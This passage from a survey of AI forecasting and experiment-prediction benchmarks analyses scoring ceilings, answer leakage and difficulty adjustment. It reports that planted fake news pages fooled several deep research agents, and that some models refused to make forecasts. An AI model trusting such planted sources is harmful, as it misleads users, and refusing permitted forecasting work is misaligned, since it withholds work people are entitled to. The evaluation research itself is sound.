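| GLM-5.3 | 0.147 | 0.140–0.155 |

A forecaster who was 87% sure every time and right 87% of the time would score about 0.116. GPT-6 Astra ran at low effort, the Claude models ran at very high effort, and Opus 5 was trained on more recent text than the others, so the ranking doesn't compare reasoning alone. FutureSearch looked for signs that Opus 5 had already seen the outcomes and found none.

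The previous edition, BTF-2, shows more about how the agents differ. In results from April 2026 on 1,417 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.130, GPT-5.4 scored 0.152 and Grok 4.20 scored 0.165. FutureSearch also reports each agent's calibration error and its refinement, which is how well it separates events that happen from events that don't. The figures fit a standard formula:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{refinement} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

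The uncertainty, about 0.20 here, is the score a forecaster would get by giving every event the same average probability. For Opus 4.6 the sum is 0.005 − 0.075 + 0.200 = 0.130. Grok 4.20 was better calibrated than Opus, with an error of 0.003, but its refinement was only 0.039, compared with 0.075 for Opus. Calibration, a main concern of the 2025 live-market forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, explains little of the difference between these agents. The weaker agents were worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones, which could come from poor evidence or poor judgement.

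Whether bots forecast as well as people depends on which people they are compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, an overview of results from the forecasting website Metaculus, puts bots close to the combined forecast of the site's users but behind its professional forecasters. Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup of summer 2026, an open contest with human entrants. An entrant called laertes, which also led that summer's bot-only tournament, finished first, and only two people scored higher than FutureSearch's bot. This doesn't contradict the overview, because the people in the Cup may be weaker forecasters than the professionals.

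The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench has hundreds of questions about events that are still undecided. It adjusts Brier scores for difficulty and converts them to a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is uninformed. In FutureSearch's standings from late autumn 2026, the top entry in the tournament table scored 69.3, and FutureSearch's best bot ranked 32nd of 588 with 66.9.

In Lee and colleagues' test, which used prediction markets from October 2025 to January 2026, none of the ten general-purpose agents beat the market overall. Seven did beat it on questions where the price was within ten points of 50%, and four did so just after a market opened, when few people had traded. By May 2026, at least one specialised system, AuditForecast, had achieved a lower (better) Brier score than the market price, on 142 questions from the exchange Polymarket (*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*,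 2026).

### Missing the evidence or misusing it

Agents make both search and reasoning mistakes, and these results don't establish how much of the forecasting error comes from each. *Dr-CiK* (2026) provides the best evidence of search failures. In it, five deep research agents, one running on GPT-5.5, searched a fixed collection of documents for information that would help them forecast a series of numbers. They usually found less than 5% of the evidence they needed, and forecasts improved substantially with good context, so we can learn little about such agents' reasoning from a wrong forecast.

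Other tests found errors after the search had succeeded. *RAP* (2026) asked four models how researchers' attention to various topics had changed and how it would change next. Search helped them less with the forecasts than with the questions about past changes. Even on past changes, a model's answer sometimes differed from the one implied by the papers available to it. *ForeSci* (2026), a set of 500 tasks about the future direction of AI research, also found cases where models failed to connect the evidence to their final decision. Letting models work as agents made their answers easier to trace to sources but, on average, only modestly improved how well those answers matched what later happened.

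Models often stay too close to an initial forecast. In *FutureSim* (2026), which replays past news to agents day by day, the researchers gave several models the weakest agent's initial forecasts. The models had the news and could revise the forecasts, but none revised them enough to reach a skill score of zero, which is what an agent gets for making no forecast. Some of the same models did much better when they started from scratch, so access to information is unlikely to be the main cause. FutureSearch describes a related error in agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, which relied too heavily on patterns in past events and gave too little thought to how the present case might differ. This is an employee's judgement from reading cases, not a measured rate.

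Agents can also trust the wrong source. The FutureX team built fake news pages supporting unlikely outcomes, such as the Utah Jazz winning the 2026 NBA championship, and included a link to the fake page in the question. Deep research agents from OpenAI, ByteDance and Alibaba accepted the false story in all five trials, even though they had also read other sources. Gemini's agent refused to use the page.

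AuditForecast's results suggest that using evidence better can matter more than finding more of it. It beat three deep research agents on the 142 Polymarket questions while making far fewer searches. One of the three ran on the same model, GPT-5.4. The paper's explanation is that ordinary research agents collect relevant facts and write a narrative around them but don't work out how far each fact should move the probability. But AuditForecast's searches were more targeted, so some of its lead may have come from finding better evidence.

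## Can models that know the science predict how an experiment turns out?

Laboratory experiments are a good way to test whether models predict badly because they lack facts. Unforeseen events are less likely to spoil a well-reasoned prediction than they are in forecasting, because researchers control the conditions and textbooks explain much of what governs the outcome.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. Giving the models relevant background facts helped only a little.

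### How SciPredict works

Specialists chose papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025, to keep the results out of the models' training text. They left out simulations and purely theoretical work. For each paper, they described the set-up and measurements, wrote a question about the outcome, and listed background facts that should help answer it. This took 7,380 hours of experts' time and cost $336,000. The models worked without web search, so they couldn't look up the results.

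| Format | Share of questions | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 40% | The right option out of three or four |
| Free-form | 32% | An answer that a judge model, following an expert's rubric, accepts |
| Numerical | 28% | A number inside a range set by an expert |

The fifteen models' scores ranged from 14.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 25.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would earn about 10% overall if each had four options. Newer models have since replaced most of the fifteen.

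A separate group of experts answered the same questions. The published percentages fit a group of 39, about three quarters of them with doctorates. Sehwag and colleagues matched them to questions by speciality, but not always closely, since the specialities listed for the particle physics questions include zoology. The experts' score corresponds to 82 right answers out of 405. They did worst in chemistry, with 9 out of 102, which accounts for nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's lead over them. The two were almost level in biology and physics.

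### One question from set-up to score

One of the physics questions is about STAR, a detector that records collisions between gold nuclei. Physicists count the protons from each collision and subtract the antiprotons. This difference varies from one collision to the next. The statistic C2 is its variance, and a second statistic, C4, also depends on how often extreme values occur. If the particles had no effect on one another, the ratio C4/C2 would be 1. The question is what ratio STAR measured at an energy of 19.6 GeV in the most head-on 5% of collisions.

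The expert answered 0.4, mainly because an earlier run of the same experiment had found a ratio of about 0.4 in such collisions. The source paper gives the new result as a point on a graph, from which the question writer estimated an accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40. A numerical answer is right if it lies between the lower and upper limits:

$$0.25 \le 0.40 \le 0.40.$$

So the expert's answer barely counts as correct, and an answer of 0.41 would have been wrong. After seeing the background facts, which explain the ratio and its baseline of 1, the expert gave the same answer.

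This was closer to retrieval than to prediction, because the expert found an earlier measurement of nearly the same quantity. The expert also cited specific figures in older papers, which suggests that the experts, unlike the models, could consult the literature.

The accepted ranges vary a lot in width. For the drift of an optical device, the range is 7.2 to 8.8 decibels, or 10% either side of the measured value, so a prediction off by slightly more than 10% fails. The range for the response time of a light-sensitive electrode is 0.0002 to 0.0042 seconds, which is wide enough that a model could be wrong by a factor of five and still pass.

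### Did the models lack the facts?

Sehwag and colleagues repeated the test with different background information in the prompt. In one version, each model wrote its own background notes before answering. In another, it received the experts' full list of facts. In a third, it received only the facts it didn't already know, which the researchers identified by turning each fact into a question. Every model already knew more than 70% of the facts on the list.

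The table shows accuracy in per cent. The average covers all the models except Llama 3.1 8B.

| | No background | Model's own notes | Only the facts it lacked | Experts' full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 25.4 | 24.4 | 27.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.6 | 19.2 | 23.2 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6 | 19.0 | 19.5 | 22.8 |
| o3-mini | 19.8 | 15.0 | 19.0 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.0 | 20.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
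| Average of 14 models | 19.9 | 19.4 | 20.5 | 23.0 |
| Human experts | 20.2 | – | – | 21.0 |

The experts' full list raised the average by about 3 points. Facts the models lacked account for only 0.6 of a point, and the rest came from restating facts they already had. With 405 questions, any one score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the differences for single models are unreliable. But all 15 models improved with the full list, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

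Sehwag and colleagues suggest that restating a known fact draws attention to it and shows how it applies. Results with the models' own notes fit this explanation, and suggest that models find it harder to choose the relevant facts than to know them. The models could have written down most of the experts' facts, yet 8 of the 14 scored lower when using their own notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, gained 3.5 points. When the researchers added each model's notes to the experts' list, 12 of the 14 did worse than with the list alone.

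The experts' lists may also have helped because the experts compiled them with the results in front of them, so their choice of facts could hint at the answer. A scientist planning the experiment would not have had such a list. For example, one question asks how white-faced and brown capuchin monkeys compare in social tolerance and problem-solving. The background mentions the "notable social tolerance" of the group that includes brown capuchins, and the right answer is that white-faced capuchins score lowest on both.

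Either way, missing background knowledge was not the main cause of the errors. Even with the full list, the best models got almost three quarters of the questions wrong, and the human experts got only three more right than before. Some of the remaining errors must come from poor reasoning, but a description of the set-up may not always determine the outcome, which would limit any predictor.

Models that did better on a hard exam tended to be only somewhat better at predicting experiments. Across the 15 models, SciPredict scores had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions with known answers. Exam scores therefore explain about a fifth of the variation in SciPredict scores between models.

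### Which predictions can a scientist trust?

A laboratory could use a predictor that was usually wrong if it knew which predictions to trust. Sehwag and colleagues therefore asked the experts and the models to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated 1 and about 80% of the time on questions they rated 5. At most a quarter of the questions can have been rated 5, because otherwise the experts' overall score would have been higher.

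The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave, and their confidence didn't predict their accuracy either. Qwen 3 235B rated its confidence 4.7 out of 5 on average and got 16.6% right, while Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.3 and got 23.0% right.

However, the models did better on the questions the experts considered feasible. So some outcomes were easier for models to predict too, but the models could not identify which ones. The experts may have had an advantage in judging feasibility if they could look things up. The STAR expert rated that question "very feasible" partly because earlier experiments had measured the ratio, and a model without search would have had to rely on having learned those results in training.

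### Predicting a benchmark score from its description

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can predict the results of AI experiments. They collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o on many benchmarks. For each score, the predicting model read a description of the task and the method, without the benchmark's name or any results, and estimated the score from 0 to 100.

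The measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimate and the published score. GPT-5's error was 14.7 points on results from 2023–2024 and 14.8 on results from 2025. Qwen3-32B's error was 19.6 in both periods. Always guessing the average score would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0. In a small trial, seven doctoral students made 140 predictions with an error of 19.6, and GPT-5 did better on the same questions.

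The researchers first planned to let GPT-5 use its built-in web search. Their audit found that this made about 70% of the source papers identifiable, so they replaced it with a tool that searches research papers but hides each question's source papers. As with event forecasts, access to more information did not help every model. With the tool, GPT-5's error fell from 14.7 to 14.0, while Qwen3-32B's rose from 19.6 to 20.8. GPT-5 made about three searches per question and Qwen3 fewer than one, but the papers they found were usually only moderately relevant.

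To rule out memorised results, the team also collected 79 scores from papers too new for search engines to have indexed. GPT-5's error was 15.0 without search and 14.1 with it, much the same as before. The error was 9.3 on the 23 predictions in which it was more than 50% confident, so its confidence was somewhat informative, unlike the models' ratings in SciPredict.

Some of this skill comes from simple cues. When Park and colleagues changed only the number of answer options in 50 descriptions, from 2 up to 20, the predicted score fell every time, by 15.6 points on average. This is sensible because more options make guessing harder. But among the 100 largest errors, about a third came from predicting a score too close to random guessing, and another third came from underestimating how mistakes build up over several steps.

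### Where models have beaten experts

The clearest case of models predicting results better than experts is in neuroscience. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, a benchmark in which test-takers try to tell an original journal abstract from a version with a different but plausible result. A later study, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used 100 pairs in which GPT-4 had made the changes, for example by turning "decreases" into "increases". The models were clearly better than the 171 neuroscientists at identifying the original.

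Models have also done well at predicting the results of social science experiments. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects across many experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than experts. It also describes blind spots in predictions about gender, ethnicity and social norms.

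Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested newer models but did not compare them directly with experts. The models received the plans that economists had registered before their studies, and their forecasts were scored on results released later. Without search, GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome being studied. Most effects in economics are small, so a forecast of zero is often close. Astra's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Its stated ranges were also informative, because its errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider.

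Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, gave five models 288 ideas for changing a machine-learning program, along with the code. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, but its predictions accounted for only half of the variation in the size of the change. All five models underestimated the large changes. The researchers had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, so a model could get the direction right by recognising a bad idea, without knowing how much it would lower the score.

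By contrast, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were no better than chance at choosing the more successful of two research ideas, even when they could search for papers. Those models are older, and two ideas that are both meant to work may be harder to tell apart than one meant to raise a score and one meant to lower it.

### Why the results differ so much

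The answer format explains part of the difference. A BrainBench test-taker sees the true result and has to recognise it, with a 50% chance of guessing right. Most SciPredict questions require the model to produce the result. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from their multiple-choice questions and kept everything else the same, nearly every model did worse. Scoring matters too, because an estimate that is off by 10 points gets substantial credit in Park and colleagues' test, while a SciPredict number just outside the accepted range gets none.

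How well a model predicts an experiment's outcome can depend more on what the experiment measures than on its field. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve current models on 116 laboratory experiments, 16 of them unpublished. The models had to rank materials or conditions by outcome. They had web access and eight hours of computing time but were not allowed to look up the results. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0 on average.

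Two of the unpublished tasks used nearly the same set of battery electrolytes, but the models' scores differed widely between them, which a single "chemistry" score would have hidden. Every model scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when predicting how well the liquids conduct electricity, but none scored above 0.07 when predicting the range of voltages they can withstand, and the lowest score was −0.55.

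On the 100 published tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 0.48, but its maker's safety filter for biological risks blocked it on 56 of them. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and scored 0.43. These averages depend on how the researchers chose the tasks. They avoided simple trends and picked most of the tasks partly for their difficulty, judged mainly from Astra's scores in a pilot.

Tu and colleagues found that the models' rankings agreed with one another more than with the measurements (0.52 compared with 0.33), which suggests that the models share mistaken assumptions. They also predicted steady trends too often. When the items differed in something like temperature or concentration, a quarter of the models' rankings followed that variable almost perfectly, but only 11% of the real results did. At its highest effort setting, Astra typically worked almost five times as long as at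 medium effort but scored no better. In Bansal and colleagues' test, however, more reasoning helped the three strongest models.

One task was to rank eight light-emitting molecules by the share of absorbed light they re-emit. All thirteen set-ups ran quantum-chemistry calculations for five to eight hours. The five that ranked the molecules by how they lose energy without emitting light scored 0.55 to 0.88. Four others relied mainly on how strongly each molecule emits, and scored −0.50 to 0.17. These four had the same tools but calculated a quantity that did not decide the result. Similarly, when SciPredict's models used their own notes, they had more trouble picking the facts that mattered than knowing them.

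## How much of the gap comes from the prediction questions themselves?

The answer to a retrieval question already exists, so a model that searched perfectly would score close to 100%. A model that reasoned perfectly would score lower on most forecasting questions, because outcomes depend partly on chance. The retrieval–prediction gap therefore compares scores with different maximums. Scoring rules, refusals and leaked answers also distort the gap, in both directions.

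### The highest score anyone could get

Suppose a token's price has a 50% chance of rising next week, a 30% chance of falling and a 20% chance of staying about the same. A perfect forecaster knows these chances but not which outcome will happen. If the test accepts one answer and marks it right or wrong, the forecaster's best policy is to answer "rise" every time, which is right half the time. A forecaster who instead picked answers at random, with "rise" 50% of the time, "fall" 30% and "same" 20%, would be right 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time.

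The achievable ceiling, which is the highest score a perfect reasoner could expect, is therefore 50% here. For a test of *N* questions, it is the average chance of each question's likeliest outcome:

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_k\, p_{ik},$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the true chance of outcome *k* on question *i*. A model that scores 25% on questions like this one has achieved half of what was attainable. That is still a bad result if the question lists the three options, since random guessing would get 33%. On an open-ended question with the same ceiling, it could be respectable.

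The ceiling splits the gap into two parts:

$$\text{gap} = (\text{retrieval score} - \text{ceiling}) + (\text{ceiling} - \text{prediction score}).$$

If the same model scores 60% on retrieval, its gap is 35 points. Ten of those points would remain even if the model forecast perfectly. Only the other 25 can come from its failings or from faults in the test.

Probability forecasts have a similar limit. If an event's true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected Brier score is

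$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when the forecast equals the true chance, but the term before it remains. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster scores 0.09 when it happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who knows nothing and guesses 50% scores 0.25, only 0.04 worse. Simulations in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) show that even perfect predictions can score close to 0.25 when about half the events happen.

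The ceiling also depends on what the forecaster can know at the time. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) defines this ceiling as the best score possible with the information available, which is lower than the score of someone who can see the future. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) notes that an event can be highly uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before the outcome. It leaves out forecasts from the last three hours because they mostly measure access to live news.

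Researchers know an event's true probability only when they set it themselves, so for real events they have to estimate the best possible score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a simulated task in which the answer to a question, a number from 25 to 75, becomes the percentage chance of a random draw, and the result of the draw is the only ground truth. If those chances were evenly spread, a forecaster who knew each one would have an average Brier score of about 0.23.

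### Strict marking widens the gap

Exact-match scoring further lowers the highest achievable score when an answer has several parts. If a forecaster has a 90% chance of getting each place in a top ten right, and the places are independent, the whole list will be right only 35% of the time. FutureX reduces this effect by giving partial credit for lists.

Numerical questions have the same problem. The 5% tolerance that Guo and colleagues allow is generous for looking up live data but can be very strict for predicting a price a week ahead. If weekly price changes follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10%, a forecaster who names the centre of the curve will be within 5% only about 38% of the time. In SciPredict, Sehwag and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell from multiple-choice to free-form to numerical questions, although the questions themselves also differed between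 formats.

The gap widens if prediction questions depend more than retrieval questions on data that an agent cannot reach. This may have happened in CryptoBench, where people could read the interactive data pages but the agents often could not. *FutureX* reduces the problem by dropping websites that its own crawler cannot read, and it obtains more than 97% of the outcomes automatically.

### Refusals, judges and expert opinions can work either way

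Refusals can widen or hide the gap, depending on how the test counts them. Suppose a model answers 60% of the prediction questions, refuses the rest, and gets half of its answers right. It scores 30% if refusals count as errors and 50% if the test leaves them out. With a retrieval score of 60%, the gap is 30 points under the first rule and 10 under the second.

CryptoBench scores a missing answer as zero. FutureX excluded OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini from its group of models without tools because they often refused to make predictions, so its results don't show what gap they would have had. But o4-mini came third overall in FutureX when it had search, so refusing doesn't prove that a model can't forecast.

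The FutureX team also tested whether missing forecasts matter by simulating 20,000 samples of 500 events and removing between 1% and 20% of each at random. The average scores remained fairly stable. This suggests that forecasts lost to technical faults have little effect, but it doesn't settle the effect of refusals, because a model may refuse the hardest questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that forecasters can improve their average score relative to the crowd by skipping questions on which they expect to do worse than their current average. Adding up the relative scores instead of averaging them removes this incentive.

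The share of missing answers varies widely. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports it in a separate column, and it never exceeds 0.27%. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave usable answers to only 1,152 of about 1,500 recent questions, while the other five models answered nearly all of them. Li and colleagues therefore compare any two models only on the questions that both answered.

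Random marking errors make the measured gap smaller. Suppose a judge marks 10% of right answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers right. A true score of 60% becomes 58%, because the model loses 6 points and gains 4. A true score of 10% becomes 18%, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 40. In general, an error rate *e* multiplies the gap by 1 − 2*e*. A judge that is stricter with forecasts than with lookups would widen the gap instead. The recorded outcomes can also be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1–5% when an automated search determines what happened.

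If the reference answer is an opinion, the score depends partly on whether the model agrees with it. FutureX filters out questions that rest on personal judgement, such as whether a user of a prediction market will finish a certain book by the end of July. CryptoBench's complex prediction questions can require a "strategic recommendation", and the benchmark includes a question only if its experts agree on the answer. Requiring agreement favours models that repeat conventional views. A model that calls a 10% token unlock neutral would presumably be marked wrong, even though Tokenomist found no clear effect on established tokens.

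### Leaked answers hide the gap

Pastcasting is a form of backtesting, which tests models on past events to avoid waiting months for outcomes. If the answer leaks to the model, the model can look it up instead of forecasting it, so the prediction score rises and the gap shrinks.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues measured how often date filters fail. For each of 393 Metaculus questions, they searched for pages dated before the question opened. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions when they used Google and 55% when they used DuckDuckGo. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another long-range missile before 2024, Google returned an article from 2016 whose sidebar mentioned a launch in December 2023.

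They then gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of these pages for 93 questions whose answers had leaked. With clean pages only, its Brier score was 0.242, almost the same as the 0.244 it got with no pages. With pages that contained strong hints or the answer itself, its score improved to 0.108. Lee and colleagues found that search improved the forecasts of all ten models in TimeSeek, but their search tool also relied on a date limit. Some of that improvement could therefore come from leakage, unless their limit worked better than the two that El Lahib and colleagues tested.

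Even with a perfect filter, later information can leak into the test in other ways. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model tested in 2025 can deduce from the current date that the answer is no, since a yes could not have been confirmed yet. At least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset and 10% in another had flaws of this kind. Search engines can also use later information to rank old pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

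Later work has made backtests more reliable. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines a date filter with a model that checks each result for leaks, limits on the dates of other data, and a block on pages that publish the outcome. In *OracleProto* (2026), an audit of 10,000 filtered search results found 137 leaks, or 1.37%. The share of questions affected could be higher, because an agent may see many results for each question. If leaks were spread at random, an agent that saw 50 results would have about an even chance of seeing at least one, though the leak might not help it answer the question.

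Models can also recall outcomes from their training data. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling them to ignore later knowledge doesn't work because they cannot reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent. Researchers usually check for this leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff, the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is uninformative. They tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after their cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the older questions, the usual sign of leakage. This is probably because models have more information about the months just before their cutoff, which legitimately helps them forecast what comes next.

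Zhang and Stadie propose detecting leakage by looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, or by comparing the model with a similar one that has an earlier cutoff. When they deliberately trained leaked information into a model, these methods detected it. They also found no significant leakage in five models that the usual check would have flagged, although a small amount could have escaped detection. They conclude that researchers can keep using backtests if they have a sound reference for comparison.

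Even partial leakage matters. If a leaked hint moves a forecast halfway from what it would otherwise have been to the true outcome, the error halves and the squared error falls by 75%.

### Copying the crowd hides it too

Live tests prevent outcomes from leaking, but a model can still copy other people's forecasts. On ForecastBench's market questions, entrants can see a recent prediction-market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 423,396 forecasts on these questions, using data from August 2026. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, compared with an uninformed score of 50. Most of these models' apparent skill on market questions therefore came from the price in the prompt. Submitting that price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

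### Telling a weak model from an unpredictable question

A model's score is easier to interpret alongside other scores on the same questions. The simplest comparison is with a forecaster who ignores the question and always gives the share of events that happen. Li and colleagues compared six models without search against this baseline on about 1,500 recent Polymarket questions. The baseline's Brier score was 0.216. Four Claude models did better, scoring 0.183 to 0.192. Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.210, which was statistically indistinguishable from the baseline, and the 7B version did worse at 0.234.

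The Claude models used information in the questions themselves to reduce the error by 11–15%. Some of that reduction could come from memory, because three of the four models have listed training cutoffs after 30 June 2025, the date from which the study counts events as new. But Opus 4.1, which has the earliest cutoff, had the best score, so memory is unlikely to explain the result. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no estimate of the best possible score, so the Claude models could be nearly perfect (if it is 0.18) or far from it (if it is 0.08).

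Market prices give a better idea of the ceiling on accuracy. Dominus found that they had an average Brier score of 0.077 on ForecastBench's questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they could see, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of comparisons. About half the questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so this low score doesn't apply to harder sets. The ceiling is also higher than the market's accuracy. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), an AI system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two beat the market alone, so the price didn't reflect everything that could be known.

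Experts scored about 20% on SciPredict, so the questions were hard for people too, but that doesn't mean nobody could do better. People have sometimes done much better than models on the same questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly Metaculus comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one of the four leads was not statistically significant. The highest achievable score on those questions was probably well above what the bots scored.

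The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the humans and AI systems having answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving systems with these old forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also says the comparison grows less reliable over time and plans a new round of human forecasts.

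Scoring probabilities instead of single answers also helps, but judging forecasters by calibration alone can penalise the better one. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecaster is more useful but worse calibrated. The second also has the better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099, where lower is better.

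Average Brier scores can also mislead when a test mixes different kinds of event. In one example, half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but gives each coin toss a 50% chance scores 0.125. Another gives every rare event a 5% chance but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses. This forecaster scores about 0.10, which looks better because lower Brier scores are better. Comparing each forecast with a baseline for the same question makes this problem easier to spot.

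Testing a model on more events helps separate skill from luck. On 16 questions where the best possible accuracy is 50%, a perfect forecaster would get four or fewer right about 4% of the time. Asking the model the same question several times reduces the randomness in its answers, but only adding events averages out chance in the outcomes. The events should also come from separate periods. Paleka and colleagues note that many questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 American election, so a model that bet on one winner had a good chance of topping the ranking.

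Another model's score on the same questions also helps to estimate the ceiling. On CryptoBench's 16 prediction questions, Grok-4 (Web) earned 31% of the points and GPT-5 earned 6%. Unless Grok-4 was lucky, the ceiling was at least 31%. GPT-5 scored 41% on retrieval, so unpredictable questions account for at most about 10 points of its 35-point gap.

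## Does the gap remain when the questions are equally hard?

A model that is equally good at retrieval and prediction can still show a large gap between them if the prediction questions are harder. Suppose it gets 80% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, whether they ask for a fact or a prediction. If four fifths of the retrieval questions are easy, it scores 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70% on retrieval. If only one fifth of the prediction questions are easy, it scores 40% on prediction, a 30-point gap due entirely to the mix of easy and hard questions.

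Difficulty stratification avoids this by comparing scores within groups of equally hard questions. In the example, the gap is zero among the easy questions and zero among the hard ones. A single figure then comes from averaging the gaps, with the same weights for both tasks:

$$\text{stratified gap} = \sum_k w_k\,(R_k - P_k),$$

where $R_k$ and $P_k$ are the retrieval and prediction scores in group *k*, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1.

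### GPT-5's gap after reweighting

CryptoBench's simple and complex groups allow a rough version of this calculation. Half of its retrieval questions are simple, but only 6 of its 16 prediction questions are. If the retrieval questions had the same mix as the prediction questions, GPT-5's simple and complex retrieval scores would average out at

$$\tfrac{6}{16} \times 58.8\% + \tfrac{10}{16} \times 23.5\% = 36.8\%.$$

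The gap shrinks from 34.9 points to 30.5, so the uneven mix accounts for about an eighth of it. For Grok-4 (Web), the same calculation reduces the gap from 18.8 points to 17.5.

GPT-5's gap is 53 points on simple questions and 17 on complex ones, so its overall gap depends on the mix of the two. Giving the prediction questions the same mix as the retrieval questions leaves a gap of 35.1 points, slightly more than before.

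The reweighted gap of 30.5 points has a 95% interval of about 12 to 49, so luck in the choice of questions is as unlikely to explain all of this gap as all of the raw one. The figures for each group are much less certain. On complex questions, the interval runs from about −8 to 41 points, and one more fully correct prediction would have cut the gap from 17 points to 7.

A larger problem is that the experts working with Guo and colleagues judged for themselves how difficult each question was, so a simple prediction may still be much harder than a simple lookup. In the later version of the paper, nine of the ten models scored lower on simple predictions than on complex retrieval. The reweighting therefore gives retrieval and prediction the same mix of difficulty labels, but the questions may still differ in actual difficulty.

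### Who decides what is hard?

Researchers can measure a question's difficulty by how well people or models do on it. Ding, Deng and colleagues used both methods in *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), which gives a numerical difficulty for every problem in six datasets. For competition maths, programming contests and chess puzzles, they used the records of human contestants. For school maths, school science and common-sense questions, they used the answers of thousands of language models. No dataset has both kinds of difficulty rating, so we can't use the collection to check whether the same problems are hard for people and models.

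Counting failures is a crude measure of difficulty, because it ignores who failed. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each language model *j* an ability $\theta_j$ and each question *i* a difficulty $b_i$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}.$$

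Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 1 and 12% at difficulty 3.

Suppose two questions each have a 60% success rate, but strong models, with an ability of 2, tried the first and weak models, with an ability of −1, tried the second. At that success rate, ability exceeds difficulty by 0.4, so the first question has a difficulty of 1.6 and the second −1.4. If every model tries every question, however, the one-parameter model ranks the questions in the same order as a simple count of failures.

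On multiple-choice tests, even a hopeless model is sometimes right. Ding and colleagues therefore also use a version with a guessing rate *c*:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}.$$

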